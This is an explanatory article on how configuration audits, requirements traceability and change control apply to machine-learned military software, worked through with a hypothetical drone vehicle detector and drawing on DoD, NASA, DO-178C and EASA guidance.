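# Configuration audits and requirements traceability for machine-learned military software

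## What do configuration audits, traceability and control boards check?

Configuration management is the engineering discipline of keeping a product, whether hardware or software, consistent with the documents that describe it for as long as anyone uses it. Armed forces depend on it because they keep equipment for decades, buy it from one company, pay another to repair it, and modify it many times. In the United States, a program office, the government team that buys a system, uses configuration management to decide whether to accept what a contractor delivers. The office relies on four checks. In a functional configuration audit, reviewers use test results to check whether an item meets its specification. In a physical configuration audit, they compare the delivered item with its documents. Requirements traceability links each requirement to the design, code and tests that satisfy it, and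 a configuration control board reviews proposed changes.

Engineers developed all four checks for products that people design. A trained model gets its behavior from data and an optimization procedure, so the checks are harder to apply to it. Where each check falls short depends on what it compares.

A hypothetical reconnaissance drone carries a camera pointed at the ground and detection software that marks the vehicles it detects in the picture and sends their positions to an operator. The specification requires the detector to find at least 90% of the vehicles present in daylight, with no cloud below the drone, at altitudes of 200 to 600 meters, over open or lightly wooded ground. The contractor must show this with 95% confidence, which means that a detector whose true rate is below 90% would pass the test no more than one time in twenty.

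### Configuration items and baselines

*MIL-HDBK-61A*, the Department of Defense's 2001 handbook on configuration management, defines a configuration item as any hardware, software or combination of the two that serves an end use and that the program has chosen to manage separately. The drone's airframe, camera and onboard software could each be one. The program could also make the vehicle detector a separate item, with its own specification, audits and record of changes.

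A baseline is the approved description of an item at a given point that people use to judge later changes. Programs set three baselines as the design becomes more detailed, and the Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guidebook* (2022) ties each to a formal review.

| Baseline | Contents | When the program sets it | Where auditors check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | The performance the whole system must reach, and how to verify it | System functional review | Functional audit of the system |
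| Allocated | The requirements that fall to each hardware and software item, and how to verify them | Preliminary design review | Functional audit of the item |
| Product | The detailed design for production, fielding and support | Critical design review (initial version), physical audit (final version) | Physical audit |

For the drone, the functional baseline would state that the system finds vehicles and reports where they are. The allocated baseline would assign the 90% detection rate to the detector and the accuracy of the reported position to a separate piece of code. The product baseline would contain the drawings, the software design and the build instructions.

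### The functional audit

A functional audit checks whether the "actual performance of the CI [configuration item] meets the requirements" in its specification, in the words of the audit chapter of the Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-61A*. The audit is mostly a review of evidence. The contractor has already run its tests, and the auditors work from the specification, the test procedures, the test data and reports, the approved changes, and any waivers that excuse the item from a requirement. For each requirement, they look for a record that somebody verified it by a suitable method. The Department of Defense accepts analysis, demonstration, examination and testing, alone or in combination.

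NASA uses the same two audits for its software. *SWE-084*, a page of NASA's software engineering handbook, contains a ten-question checklist for the functional audit. Among other things, the auditor must check whether the team completed its testing and verified every functional and performance requirement. If testing could not fully confirm a performance figure, the auditor checks whether analysis or simulation supports it. NASA cautions that an audit covers only a sample of the records and that auditors should have no direct responsibility for the software they audit. Auditors may rerun some tests themselves.

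Department policy requires a functional audit on a US program. The program manager approves, funds and staffs the audit, and the systems engineer plans and runs it. The government normally audits the system and the items whose performance specifications it controls. The contractor should audit every item it delivers, especially those the government will not audit, and it audits subcontractors' items at the subcontractors' plants. On a large system, the auditors may audit one functional area at a time and finish with a summary audit.

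A shortfall against the specification becomes an action item, which the contractor must correct under the existing contract. The auditors can treat the requirements as fulfilled only once every action item is closed. For the drone, an auditor would find the test for the 90% requirement, then check that the test images fall within the stated conditions, that the contractor tested the version it is delivering, and that the number of vehicles found supports the claim.

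### The specification and the user's need

A detector can pass this audit and still not meet the needs of the soldiers who use it. Suppose a unit flies the drone at dusk over vehicles under camouflage netting, and the detector misses most of them. If the specification covers only daylight, the detector has not failed any requirement. Operational testers, who belong to separate organizations in the military services, would catch the problem because they judge whether the system does what its users need.

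The remedies differ too. Under the Department of Defense handbook, the contractor is responsible for fixing a failure to meet the specification, without a contract change. A failure to meet the user's statement of need usually leads to an engineering change proposal, a contract change or both, to rewrite the specification or pay for a better design. If the detector found only 80% of vehicles in daylight, the contractor would have to fix it. If it finds 95% in daylight and 30% at dusk, the government probably has to buy an improvement.

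Operational tests and functional audits overlap somewhat. Operational tests sometimes expose a breach of the specification, and the Department of Defense allows results from early operational assessments as evidence in a functional audit. But what a functional audit can establish about a detector still depends on how well the specification's writers foresaw where soldiers would use it.

### The physical audit

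In a physical audit, the team aims to "verify that the related design documentation matches the design of the deliverable CI" (configuration item). For hardware, the team may take a production unit apart, check the pieces against the drawings and reassemble it. For software, the Department of Defense calls for a detailed audit of the design documentation, the listings (printed source code) and the manuals. NASA has its auditors compare the overall architecture with the detailed design and check the code modules against coding standards. At delivery, they also confirm that every file is present in the version listed in the release document.

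The audit process overview in the Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-61A* lists build instructions and engineering tools as inputs, along with the item and its drawings. The tools include the software environment in which the contractor developed, produced and tested the product. This has some importance for trained models, because their weights are the output of such an environment.

Physical auditors also verify that any part the contractor redesigned after the functional audit still meets its specification, and they examine the processes the contractor will use to produce the item. Hardware programs often wait for the first production units before holding the physical audit. Software needs no production line, and the version that passed its tests is normally the version that ships, so a program can hold the functional and physical audits of its software at the same time.

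When the item and its documents disagree, the contractor must correct one or the other. The same comparison is useful years later, because records stop matching the items in service. The Department of Defense blames haste, unauthorized changes, overwork, unfinished paperwork and taking parts from one unit to repair another. Once the first physical audit closes, the product baseline is final, and every later alteration requires a formal engineering change.

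Who performs the audit depends on who controls the detailed design. The procurement reforms of the 1990s moved the Department toward buying against performance specifications, which leave the design to the contractor. A contractor that controls the design should conduct the physical audit internally. A program office that buys a vehicle detector on these terms may therefore never compare the weights or the training records with anything, unless it writes the right to do so into the contract.

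### Requirements traceability

Engineers usually record traceability in a requirements traceability matrix, a table with a row for each requirement and columns for the parts of the design, source code and test procedures that implement or verify it. The links start at the document in which military users state their need, continue through the system specification and the specifications of each item, and end at the code and tests. Software engineers often divide the item specifications further into high-level and low-level requirements.

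The systems engineer must ensure that the links work in both directions, and reviewers check them in stages. At the system requirements review, they look for documented links between the users' draft requirements, the contractor's statement of work and the system specification. At the critical design review, the Department of Defense expects a complete and consistent trace among all three baselines. At the functional audit, which comes last, NASA has auditors confirm that every system and software requirement traces to the design, the source code and the test procedures.

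Reading the matrix forward reveals requirements that nobody implemented or tested, while reading it backward reveals code that no requirement calls for. That code may be a leftover from an older product or a function somebody added without approval. These gaps go on the list of open items. Engineers then write the missing test, remove the code, or add a requirement that explains why the code is there.

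Suppose a drone's specification requires it to report a vehicle's position to within 20 meters. An engineer can trace that requirement to a formula in the design document, then to a function a few dozen lines long, and then to a test on vehicles at surveyed positions.

### The control board

After a program approves a baseline, nobody may change it without permission. A contractor that wants a change submits an engineering change proposal, which describes the change, the reason for it and how the contractor will verify the result. The Department's standard form for these proposals is DD Form 1692, one of five forms that a working group revised, according to the Defense Standardization Program's *DSP Journal* (2015).

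The control board consists of technical and administrative representatives. They compare a proposed change with the current baseline, consider its effects on the item and everything the item connects to, and recommend approval or disapproval. The program manager chairs the board that controls the system specification and, after the critical design review, takes over decisions on major changes to the detailed design from the contractor. A written directive records the outcome. If the change is approved, the contractor makes it, revises the documents and carries out the verification.

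The government can also accept items that depart from their baseline. In a deviation, it agrees in writing to accept units that do not meet a particular requirement, either in a certain number or for a certain period. Unlike an approved change, a deviation leaves the documents as they were.

According to the Department of Defense handbook, verifying a change can take anything from a simple analysis of the new design's similarity to the old one to a long test program on the scale of the original. The department requires only the verification written into each change proposal, not a complete retest or a new functional audit. This saves a great deal of money. It is reasonable as long as an engineer can tell from the design which functions a change will affect, as is usually possible with a new mounting bracket or twenty altered lines of code.

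### The handbooks and standards in force

MIL-HDBK-61B, *Configuration Management Guidance*, replaced the 2001 handbook on April 7, 2020. According to the Defense Standardization Program (2021), the Department of Defense's standards office, the new edition is 60% shorter because most of the detail is now in a family of documents from SAE International, an engineering standards body. A change notice to the handbook has since come out.

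The two audits appear to have changed little in this reorganization. In its 2022 guidebook, the Department of Defense defines the physical audit in almost the same words as in 2001 and still describes the functional audit as a comparison of performance with specification. The department also refines the names, using "functional configuration audit" for the elements of a system and "system verification review" for the whole system, though it acknowledges that people sometimes use the two terms for the same event.

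The Department of Defense (2020) issued MIL-HDBK-61B as guidance that cannot be cited as a requirement, so it does not bind contractors. Their obligations come from the contract. To set those obligations, programs can use SAE's *Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts*, a standard that the buyer tailors to each purchase. Earlier programs worked under the Department of Defense's more prescriptive *Configuration Management* (1992), which included sample checklists and certification packages for both audits. The Department has since cancelled it.

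The *Configuration Management Aide Memoire* (2017), a guide for Ministry of Defence staff, gives the British equivalents as the policy JSP 945 and the contract standard Def Stan 05-057, with NATO's ACMP 2009 for multinational projects. The ministry also recognizes a third audit, for software, in which auditors compare the loaded program with its listing, its requirements and the coding standards.

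### How engineers train a detector

A trained model consists of an architecture and weights. The architecture is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, which engineers choose and write in perhaps a few hundred lines of code. The first layer multiplies the pixel values by certain numbers, adds up the results, replaces negative sums with zero and passes the output to the next layer, which repeats the process. The weights are the numbers that these operations use. A modest vehicle detector might have 25 million of them.

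Training sets the weights. Engineers collect aerial photographs, and people draw a box around every vehicle in each one. In the simplest case the weights start at random values, so the network's first outputs are meaningless. The training program then repeats a short cycle. It runs a small batch of photographs through the network, compares the boxes that come out with the boxes that people drew, and computes a single number, the loss, which is larger the worse the match. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. The program then adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

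new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight)

The engineers pick the learning rate, a small number such as 0.001. With 30,000 photographs in batches of 32, one pass through the collection takes about 940 cycles, and a hundred passes take about 94,000. The engineers periodically test the model on photographs they held back from training, and at the end they keep the version that did best. They choose the photographs, the architecture, the loss and the settings, but they do not choose any of the 25 million weights.

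The work leaves behind the photographs with their boxes, the code that defines the architecture, the training script, and the training configuration (the settings, software versions and random seeds of the run). It also leaves a weights file, which is about 100 megabytes at four bytes per weight. The drone carries only the architecture, the weights, and some conventional software that feeds in camera frames and discards detections that score below a threshold.

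### The assumption behind the checks

Under EIA-649, the general industry standard behind the defense documents, verification and audit are meant to establish that the design achieves the documented requirements and that the documents record the design accurately, according to the excerpt in GlobalSpec's *National Consensus Standard for Configuration Management*. Both checks depend on an assumption that engineers ordinarily take for granted, that a document sets out how the item is meant to work and someone can compare the item with it. The timetable of a US program also depends on this assumption, because coding starts after the critical design review, by which point 75 to 90 percent of the drawings and software design specifications should, as a general rule, be complete.

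Where the assumption holds, the comparison can be very effective. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after a contractor's ground software produced thruster data in English units, although the specification called for metric. Anyone comparing the code with the specification could have seen the mismatch. According to NASA's audit guidance, the investigators recommended such an audit for all data passing between the contractor and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

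The drone's position code can be audited the same way. Over flat ground, the horizontal distance to a vehicle is the drone's altitude multiplied by the tangent of the camera's angle from the vertical. At 400 meters and 30 degrees, the distance is about 231 meters. An auditor can find the formula in both the design document and the source code, and work the example by hand.

The detector has no such formula. Its architecture code is a poor substitute, since the same code trained on different photographs would detect cattle instead of trucks. The functional auditor can still compare the test results with a required detection rate, and the physical auditor can still match a file to a record. But no one has written down how the detector tells a truck from a shed, so neither auditor has a description of it to work from.

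## Can requirements be traced into a trained model?

A traceability matrix for the drone would have a row for the 90% detection rate, and the contractor has to fill in that row's source code column. The contractor could truthfully enter the name of the weights file, but the same entry would fit every other requirement on the detector, so nobody could use it to find a mistake. Civil aviation engineers ran into this difficulty early because their rules on what a trace must connect are unusually exact.

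### Tracing under DO-178C

DO-178C is the 2011 standard that American and European regulators accept for software on civil aircraft. It sorts software by how bad a failure could be, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on safety). At Levels A to C, developers write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough that "Source Code can be directly implemented without further information" (definition quoted in Aravantinos and Diehl, *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). To get from the high-level requirements to the low-level ones, engineers split the function into components and write low-level requirements for each.

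In the drone's position code, for example, the high-level requirement is to report a vehicle's position to within 20 meters. Engineers assign one component to compute the horizontal distance to the vehicle and another to convert distance and heading into map coordinates. The first component's low-level requirement is the formula based on altitude and camera angle, which a programmer can code directly. The trace can be as simple as a comment above the function with the requirement's number, which engineers usually add by hand.

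Suppose they also write a low-level requirement to ignore any vehicle more than 50 degrees from the vertical. From a height of 400 meters, a one-degree error in the camera angle moves the computed position by about 9 meters at 30 degrees but by 29 meters at 60. No high-level requirement mentions a cut-off, so aviation engineers would call this a derived requirement. They must report it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, because it stops the drone from reporting vehicles near the edge of the picture.

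Aravantinos and Diehl describe a trace as a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument. Tracing, they say, at least forces somebody to think about why the code is there. It doesn't prove that the code is right. Developers may write the code first and the requirements afterwards, as long as the finished set is consistent.

These links expose the same two faults as any traceability matrix. One is a requirement that nobody implemented. If the specification requires the drone to mark a position as unreliable when its altimeter fails, and no function has that requirement's number above it, somebody probably forgot to write that function.

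The other is code that no one required. Suppose the programmers reused a function from an earlier project that mapped parked cars, and it averages each position over the last ten seconds. A truck moving at 15 meters per second covers 150 meters in that time, so its reported position would trail its true position by about 75 meters. The contractor's tests would not reveal this error if they used only stationary vehicles at surveyed positions. A reviewer tracing the code back through the matrix would find that the function matched no requirement and ask what it was for.

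### Why a detector has no low-level requirements

Writers on neural networks had mentioned traceability as a problem since at least 1996 without solving it. Aravantinos and Diehl, then at the fortiss research institute in Munich, were the first to work out in detail where tracing fails. They start from the definition above, under which a low-level requirement must contain everything a programmer needs. Engineers can write such requirements only after they have broken the function into pieces small enough to specify, but they turn to neural networks when they have failed to do this. In computer vision, networks that found better decompositions in training outperformed decades of hand-designed methods. A function worth giving to a network therefore generally has no low-level requirements for the code to trace to.

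Requirements for how the drone should recognize a truck are hard to write. "A rectangle 4 to 12 meters long" fits many trucks, but it also fits sheds and shipping containers. Requiring visible wheels doesn't help much, because wheels are hard to see from directly above. A rule about straight edges fails when a tree hides half the vehicle, and an exception for trees could cause the drone to mistake fallen logs for trucks.

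The argument depends on engineers using networks only where decomposition has failed, which isn't always the case. The avionics maker Collins Aerospace has built a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, it does the work of a conventional algorithm that needs more computing power. Here engineers already have a decomposition and can compare the network's answers with the algorithm's. But the weights don't correspond to any step of the algorithm, so requirements still can't be traced into the network. For vehicles seen from the air, no older algorithm is good enough to serve as a reference, and the argument applies in full.

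### Tracing requirements into the training data

Aravantinos and Diehl propose treating a network's training data, architecture and training configuration as its low-level requirements. They reason that low-level requirements are whatever suffices to produce the code, and the training software needs nothing else. The source code consists of the arithmetic that engineers wrote and the weights that training produced. Test photographs serve as high-level tests, although nobody expects a network to pass all of them. Their scheme has no low-level tests, because there are no conventional low-level requirements to test.

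Some of the new links are simple. For example, the team records which version of the dataset produced which weights, which developers easily lose track of. Tracing the training data to the high-level requirement doesn't justify any particular photograph, because all 30,000 of the drone's photographs trace to "find vehicles in daylight".

Aravantinos and Diehl therefore put a new document, which they call a domain coverage model, between the requirement and the data. It divides the operating conditions finely enough that different photographs trace to different parts. For a car that must recognize obstacles in a city, the parts might include one-way streets and roundabouts. Writing the model can also expose a vague requirement, for instance when engineers must decide whether a highway inside the city limits counts as urban.

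The drone's engineers might combine five classes of vehicle with two kinds of ground, four bands of altitude and three heights of the sun. That makes 120 cells, averaging 250 photographs each. Adding four seasons and six paint colors makes 2,880 cells, averaging about ten photographs each. Aravantinos and Diehl say that a cell with too many photographs is too coarse to justify any of them, while cells with too few are so fine that nobody will ever fill them all, but they don't define "too many" or "too few".

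They also accept that engineers may be able to choose the right level of detail only after they have collected at least some of the data. That is realistic, but it weakens the model as evidence for an audit, because a contractor that has already seen its photographs can define the cells so that none is empty. If no collection flight encountered snow, the contractor may never think to add a row for it.

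### Tracing the engineers' decisions

The link from the data to the weights is much harder to trace. Training software can in principle identify which photographs influenced a given weight most. Aravantinos and Diehl dismiss such traces, because a reviewer who can't tell what a weight does learns nothing from knowing which photographs shaped it. In 2018 they thought it impossible to interpret a single neuron's role, but later research has weakened that judgment.

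Their alternative is to trace the engineers' decisions. Engineers develop a network by trial and error, so they link each version to the previous version and to that version's score on an agreed metric. A reviewer can then check that every change improved the score. If the team changes the metric during development, it has to recheck the whole chain of versions.

Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could cheat by delivering the last version and claiming it was the first attempt. They consider making every project start from a catalogue of approved simple networks and grow in small steps, such as one layer at a time. But some networks perform well only after several more layers are added, and the rule would block them. A full development history might also reveal a contractor's trade secrets.

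Their scheme covers only functional requirements and supervised learning, in which people label the examples, and it stops before the software reaches the target hardware. It assumes a fixed dataset, which they concede is unrealistic for most projects. It also has no satisfactory trace for a network that starts from weights trained for a different task, a common way to build a detector.

SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, rejected the paper in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl published the reviews along with it. One reviewer objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its high-level requirements. The objection is sound, because a full set of cells shows only that the contractor had photographs of every listed situation, and the detector may still have learned little from some of them. Another reviewer complained that the proposal included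 no evaluation.

### Treating the trained model as a requirement

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, argue instead that the trained model can serve as the low-level requirements. A trained network is a list of simple arithmetic operations, and a programmer can write code from it with little further information. They borrow the idea from DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C for projects in which engineers design software as an executable model. Under this approach, training takes place before the software project starts, and the software team receives the finished model as an input.

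This makes one link easy, because each matrix multiplication in the source code implements one in the model. But the link from the model up to the requirement "find 90% of vehicles" is still missing, and Dmitriev and colleagues say developers cannot achieve the traceability objectives for it. DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements at Level D, the level for software whose failure would have only minor effects, so they conclude that a Level D network can meet every objective that applies to it.

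Both schemes lose the trace at training, where the model's behavior originates. Aravantinos and Diehl can link requirements to photographs but have no useful link from photographs to weights. Dmitriev and colleagues can trace weights to code, but they have no link from requirements to weights.

Dmitriev and colleagues also consider storing the weights as a "parameter data item", a configuration table that the program loads separately. DO-178C would then require the developer to verify all behavior that results from the table's contents. This is practical for a small table of settings but, in their view, impossible for the weights of a large network.

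A military program should be careful about relying on the Level D exemption, because the levels grade a failure by its effect on aircraft safety. A detector that does not affect the flight controls might qualify for a low level even if soldiers use its output to aim artillery.

The aviation industry broadly accepts the diagnosis. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, published a statement of concerns about machine learning in April 2021. In slides on its draft standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee noted that the low-level design a machine develops is "not directly traceable to functional needs". The draft covers software up to Level C, where the Level D exemption doesn't apply, so the committee must find a substitute for the missing trace. It had aimed to publish the standard in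 June 2026, but EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development in its annual report that month.

### Why structural coverage fails too

DO-178C has a second way of finding code that no requirement calls for. Developers write tests from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the source code the tests reached (structural coverage). If a part never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

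The coverage measures become stricter as the software becomes more critical. The simplest checks whether every statement ran. The next checks whether every decision in the program came out both true and false. The strictest, modified condition/decision coverage, also requires tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself. If the drone's averaging function started only after the camera had followed a vehicle for ten seconds, and every test lasted five seconds, the coverage report would show that the function never ran.

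A detector's code contains almost no decisions. For every picture, the program multiplies, adds and replaces negative sums with zero, layer after layer. It runs the same lines for a photograph of an empty field as for one of a tank column. Even if the programmer writes the replacement with zero as a decision, one photograph normally produces so many sums that both outcomes occur. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a result from the DeepXplore testing project, in which a single random input achieved 100% code coverage. Counting neurons instead of lines doesn't help much, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out.

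The detector distinguishes trucks from sheds using the values of its weights, which structural coverage doesn't measure. A contractor could therefore test the detector on one photograph and truthfully report complete coverage.

In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, slides from Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) makes the same criticism of coverage and a stronger one of tracing. Cofer calls the traceability objectives "irrelevant" to a network because its weights, neurons, layers and individual lines of code don't represent design choices traceable to a specific requirement.

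This is a stronger position than that of Dmitriev and colleagues, who call the objectives unachievable. A developer who accepts their view might stay at Level D or wait for better methods. If the objectives are irrelevant, the developer should stop trying to meet them and work directly on the problem they were meant to solve, which Cofer describes as showing that training has introduced no unintended behavior.

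Cofer is right about the weights, since nobody chose them. A trace to the training data still connects a requirement with a human decision, because someone selected the photographs and can be asked why. Cofer also lists the completeness of that data as an open question.

### Traceability in Pentagon policy

The Pentagon uses "traceable" in another sense. Its 2020 ethical principles for AI require relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and of how developers made it. A 2021 memorandum from the Deputy Secretary of Defense specifies that this includes "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". Someone with the right records should be able to reconstruct how a model came to behave as it does.

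The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, recommends two documents for this purpose, both written by the developers. A model card describes the model's type, intended use, and known shortcomings. A data card records where the data came from, when and why they were collected, what the labels mean, every transformation applied to the data, and any known limitations. It should also indicate whether any of the data are synthetic.

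A program can satisfy one meaning of traceability and fail the other. The drone's position code could have a perfect matrix even if its author kept no notes on how it was written, because DO-178C concerns the finished set of documents. Nobody may be able to say which requirement any of the detector's weights serves, even with complete records of everything from the flight logs to the random seed. If a contract asks only for a "traceable" model, the contractor may deliver a data card when the auditor expects a matrix.

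The Department of Defense also considers the cards useful for planning tests, since they identify areas of risk, and treats a detailed model card as a good sign about the contractor. But the cards contain only what the developers know about their product, so they omit any fault the developers never noticed. The department wants testers to check for themselves whether the data cover the whole mission and whether the labels mark every feature that matters to it. Testers may be able to do this only if the contract gives the government the right to see the data.

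### Three faults in the drone's detector

Three hypothetical faults show what each kind of trace can catch.

In the first case, the contractor photographed vehicles at a base that had no fuel tankers. Tankers make up 5% of vehicles in the field, and the detector misses all of them but finds 94% of other vehicles. Its true detection rate is therefore 89.3%, which is below the requirement. The test photographs come from the same base, so the measured rate is 94%.

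In the second, nearly all the photographs come from sunny days, and the detector has learned to identify vehicles by the dark strip of shadow beside them. The specification excludes cloud below the drone but not above it, so the requirement covers overcast days. On those days the detector finds only 40% of vehicles.

In the third, the contractor corrected 2,000 badly drawn boxes but then mistakenly trained the final model on the uncorrected dataset.

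| Fault | Matrix from requirement to code | Domain coverage model | History of versions and scores | Data card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tankers | Misses it | Catches it, if tankers have their own cells | Misses it | May reveal it, if the labels distinguish types of vehicle |
| Reliance on shadows | Misses it | Shows a shortage of overcast photographs, if the sky is one of the categories | Records it as an improvement | May hint at it through the dates of the flights |
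| Wrong version of the data | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it, if each entry names the dataset version | May catch it, if the card names the version |

The missing tankers resemble a requirement that nobody implemented. The specification calls for "vehicles", but the data contain no tankers. Tracing the requirement into the data can reveal this fault, much as the matrix reveals a forgotten function, but only if someone thought of tankers when writing the cells.

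The detector's reliance on shadows resembles code that nobody asked for, but the traces are much worse at exposing it. There is no function for a reviewer to find. The version history is misleading, because if the test photographs are as sunny as the training ones, every change that made the detector rely more on shadows may have raised its score. The domain coverage model can reveal a shortage of overcast photographs, but that doesn't show that the detector relies on shadows, since it might have learned to manage without them.

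A trace can also look complete when the detector performs poorly. Suppose that 3% of the photographs, or 900, show overcast scenes, so the cells are no longer empty. If the detector finds 95% of vehicles in sun and 40% under cloud, and the test photographs have the same mix, its overall score is still about 93%. The contractor would notice the problem only by scoring the overcast photographs separately. Testers can use the cells to decide how to divide up the results, but the trace alone would not reveal the fault.

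### What European guidance asks developers to trace

In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, described the chain from data to deployed model in more detail than the Pentagon has. The paper guides companies that apply for approval before formal rules exist. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. According to the trade publication Unmanned Airspace, the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to add them to the rules for particular parts of aviation.

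Under the concept paper, a developer traces the model's operating conditions to those of the larger system. It traces each dataset back to the source data, through every intermediate version, and shows that each processing step is reproducible. It documents the training results and provides evidence that training is reproducible too. After training, it identifies every conversion the model goes through on the way to the aircraft and verifies that none has harmed the model's properties. The collected data, the datasets and the tools that transformed the data become configuration items. A developer that uses outside data, such as purchased photographs, may count a later stage as the data's origin if it explains how the supplier handled the data before that.

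EASA recognizes that this work produces requirements that may not trace to higher-level requirements, and treats them as derived requirements. The developer must validate them and pass them to the safety assessors, as the drone's engineers did with their 50-degree cut-off. The same procedure achieves less here, because a safety assessor can work out what happens when the drone ignores vehicles beyond 50 degrees, but nobody can work out from a learning rate of 0.001 or the choice of loss which vehicles the detector will miss.

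The concept paper also describes a method similar to the domain coverage model. EASA suggests dividing the operating conditions into boxes, with one dimension for each parameter, and counting the data points in each box. Experts on the larger system and on the model should review the parameters and their ranges, which makes it harder for a contractor to choose boxes that make its data look more complete than it is. EASA expects developers to need several methods and a lot of expert judgment, and it notes that nobody can list every possible background in a set of images.

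When developers check the trained model's performance, EASA expects them to cover all pairs of parameters. In the finer version of the drone's grid, that means 235 pairs of values instead of 2,880 cells. Testing pairs is far more practical, but it can miss some faults. A detector that fails only on small vehicles seen from high up when the sun is low could still do reasonably well on every pair.

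These records restore some of the lost traceability. An auditor can follow the links from "lightly wooded ground at 500 meters" and find that no photographs cover it. If the model misbehaves in service, engineers can look for the cause in the data and the training runs. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that the records also help an auditor confirm that the delivered model comes from a known dataset and training setup.

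These records don't restore the backward trace from something the software does to the requirement that calls for it. They link a dataset to the weights it produced, but they don't show what the detector learned from the photographs. EASA looks for unintended behavior through the tests and coverage checks of what it calls learning assurance, and separately through methods for explaining how a model produces its outputs. If the drone starts marking long shadows as trucks, the contractor can use the records to trace the problem to a summer of cloudless flights, collect better photographs and retrain. But the program office would have had the same complete records when it accepted the detector, and they would not have shown that it had learned to mistake shadows for trucks.

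## What can an auditor learn by inspecting the weights?

If the drone's detector has learned to rely on shadows, that reliance is somewhere in its weights, because the weights and the architecture together determine every box it draws. A program office that has both has a complete description of what the detector does, but that description is hard to interpret.

An auditor who finds the number 50 in the drone's position code can look up the requirement for the 50-degree cut-off and ask its author why it isn't 45. The auditor can't do this for a weight of, say, −0.0382 at position 11,204,317 in the weights file, because nobody chose it. Its effect also depends on the other weights, because the detector adds the weight's contribution to hundreds of others.

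Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explained in 2023 that engineers know the arithmetic of a network exactly but not why it produces the behavior they see, which makes a model hard to certify. The Department of Defense warns its test teams that a model's parameters have no natural interpretation, so it is hard to predict which inputs the model will handle dependably.

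### Different files for the same function

The problem already appears in a network small enough to work by hand. It has one input, x, and two neurons, units that each compute a sum and replace it with zero if it is negative. Engineers write that replacement as relu, so relu(3) = 3 and relu(−3) = 0. The network computes

f(x) = 2·relu(x) − relu(x − 1)

For x = 0.5 the output is 1, and for x = 2 it is 4 − 1 = 3. For each neuron, the weights file contains an input weight, a bias that the network adds before applying relu, and an output weight.

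| Version of the file | First neuron (input weight, bias, output weight) | Second neuron (input weight, bias, output weight) | Output at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0, 2 | 1, −1, −1 | 3 |
| Neurons swapped | 1, −1, −1 | 1, 0, 2 | 3 |
| First neuron rescaled | 3, 0, 2/3 | 1, −1, −1 | 3 |

All three versions give the same output for every x. Swapping the neurons changes only the order of the addition. Rescaling works because relu(3x) is three times relu(x), and dividing the output weight by three cancels the factor. For the second neuron, an engineer would have to triple the bias as well. A computer can't store two thirds exactly, so the third version may be off in about the seventh digit, an error that doubling and halving would avoid.

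The neurons in a layer of 100 can be arranged in about 9 × 10^157 orders without changing the layer's function, and each neuron can also take any positive scale. Two detectors could therefore behave identically even though their files look unrelated. Comparing the files number by number shows whether they are identical, but a cryptographic hash does this faster. If the files differ, the auditor still doesn't know whether the detectors behave differently. The size of a single weight isn't informative either, since the 3 in the last row matters no more than the 1 it replaced.

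A tiny difference can matter, though. Suppose x measures how strongly a patch of the picture resembles a truck, and the drone marks a vehicle whenever f(x) is at least 3. A patch with x = 2.01 gives 4.02 − 1.01 = 3.01, so the drone marks it. If the second neuron's bias changes from −1 to −0.98, the same patch gives 4.02 − 1.03 = 2.99, and the drone does not mark it.

The new bias reverses the decision only for patches with x between 2 and 2.02. A clear view of a truck, with x = 3, still scores 3.98. An auditor who noticed the altered bias couldn't tell whether it was harmless without knowing how many real vehicles fall into that band, which depends on the photographs and isn't recorded in the file. There might be none, or hundreds of trucks half hidden by trees.

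An auditor can easily read some facts from the file and the architecture code, such as how many kinds of object the detector can report and what size of image it accepts. Suppose it accepts images 640 pixels wide, and the software shrinks every camera frame to fit. From 600 meters, a downward-pointing lens with a 60-degree field of view covers a width of about 690 meters on the ground. Each pixel then covers more than a meter, so a 4-meter car is less than four pixels long. The auditor could question the 90% requirement at that altitude without interpreting the weights.

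### Explaining one detection at a time

A test set covers only a small part of the possible inputs, so a model can do well on it by luck. The Department of Defense therefore wants evidence that a model reaches its decisions for the right reasons. It describes several methods for finding which parts of an input most influenced an output.

One method is the saliency map, which shows how fast the detector's score for "truck" would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. This rate is the slope of the output with respect to that pixel, similar to the slope of the loss that training computes for each weight. Software colors the pixels with the steepest slopes, and an engineer checks whether they lie on the truck, its shadow or the road.

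The slope can be misleading because it describes only the effect of very small changes. If the first output weight in the two-neuron network were 1 instead of 2, the function would be relu(x) − relu(x − 1), which rises to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 3 its slope is zero, so a saliency map would mark the input as irrelevant, yet setting x to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. Likewise, when a detector's score for a truck is close to its maximum, the slope with respect to the pixels responsible can be almost zero.

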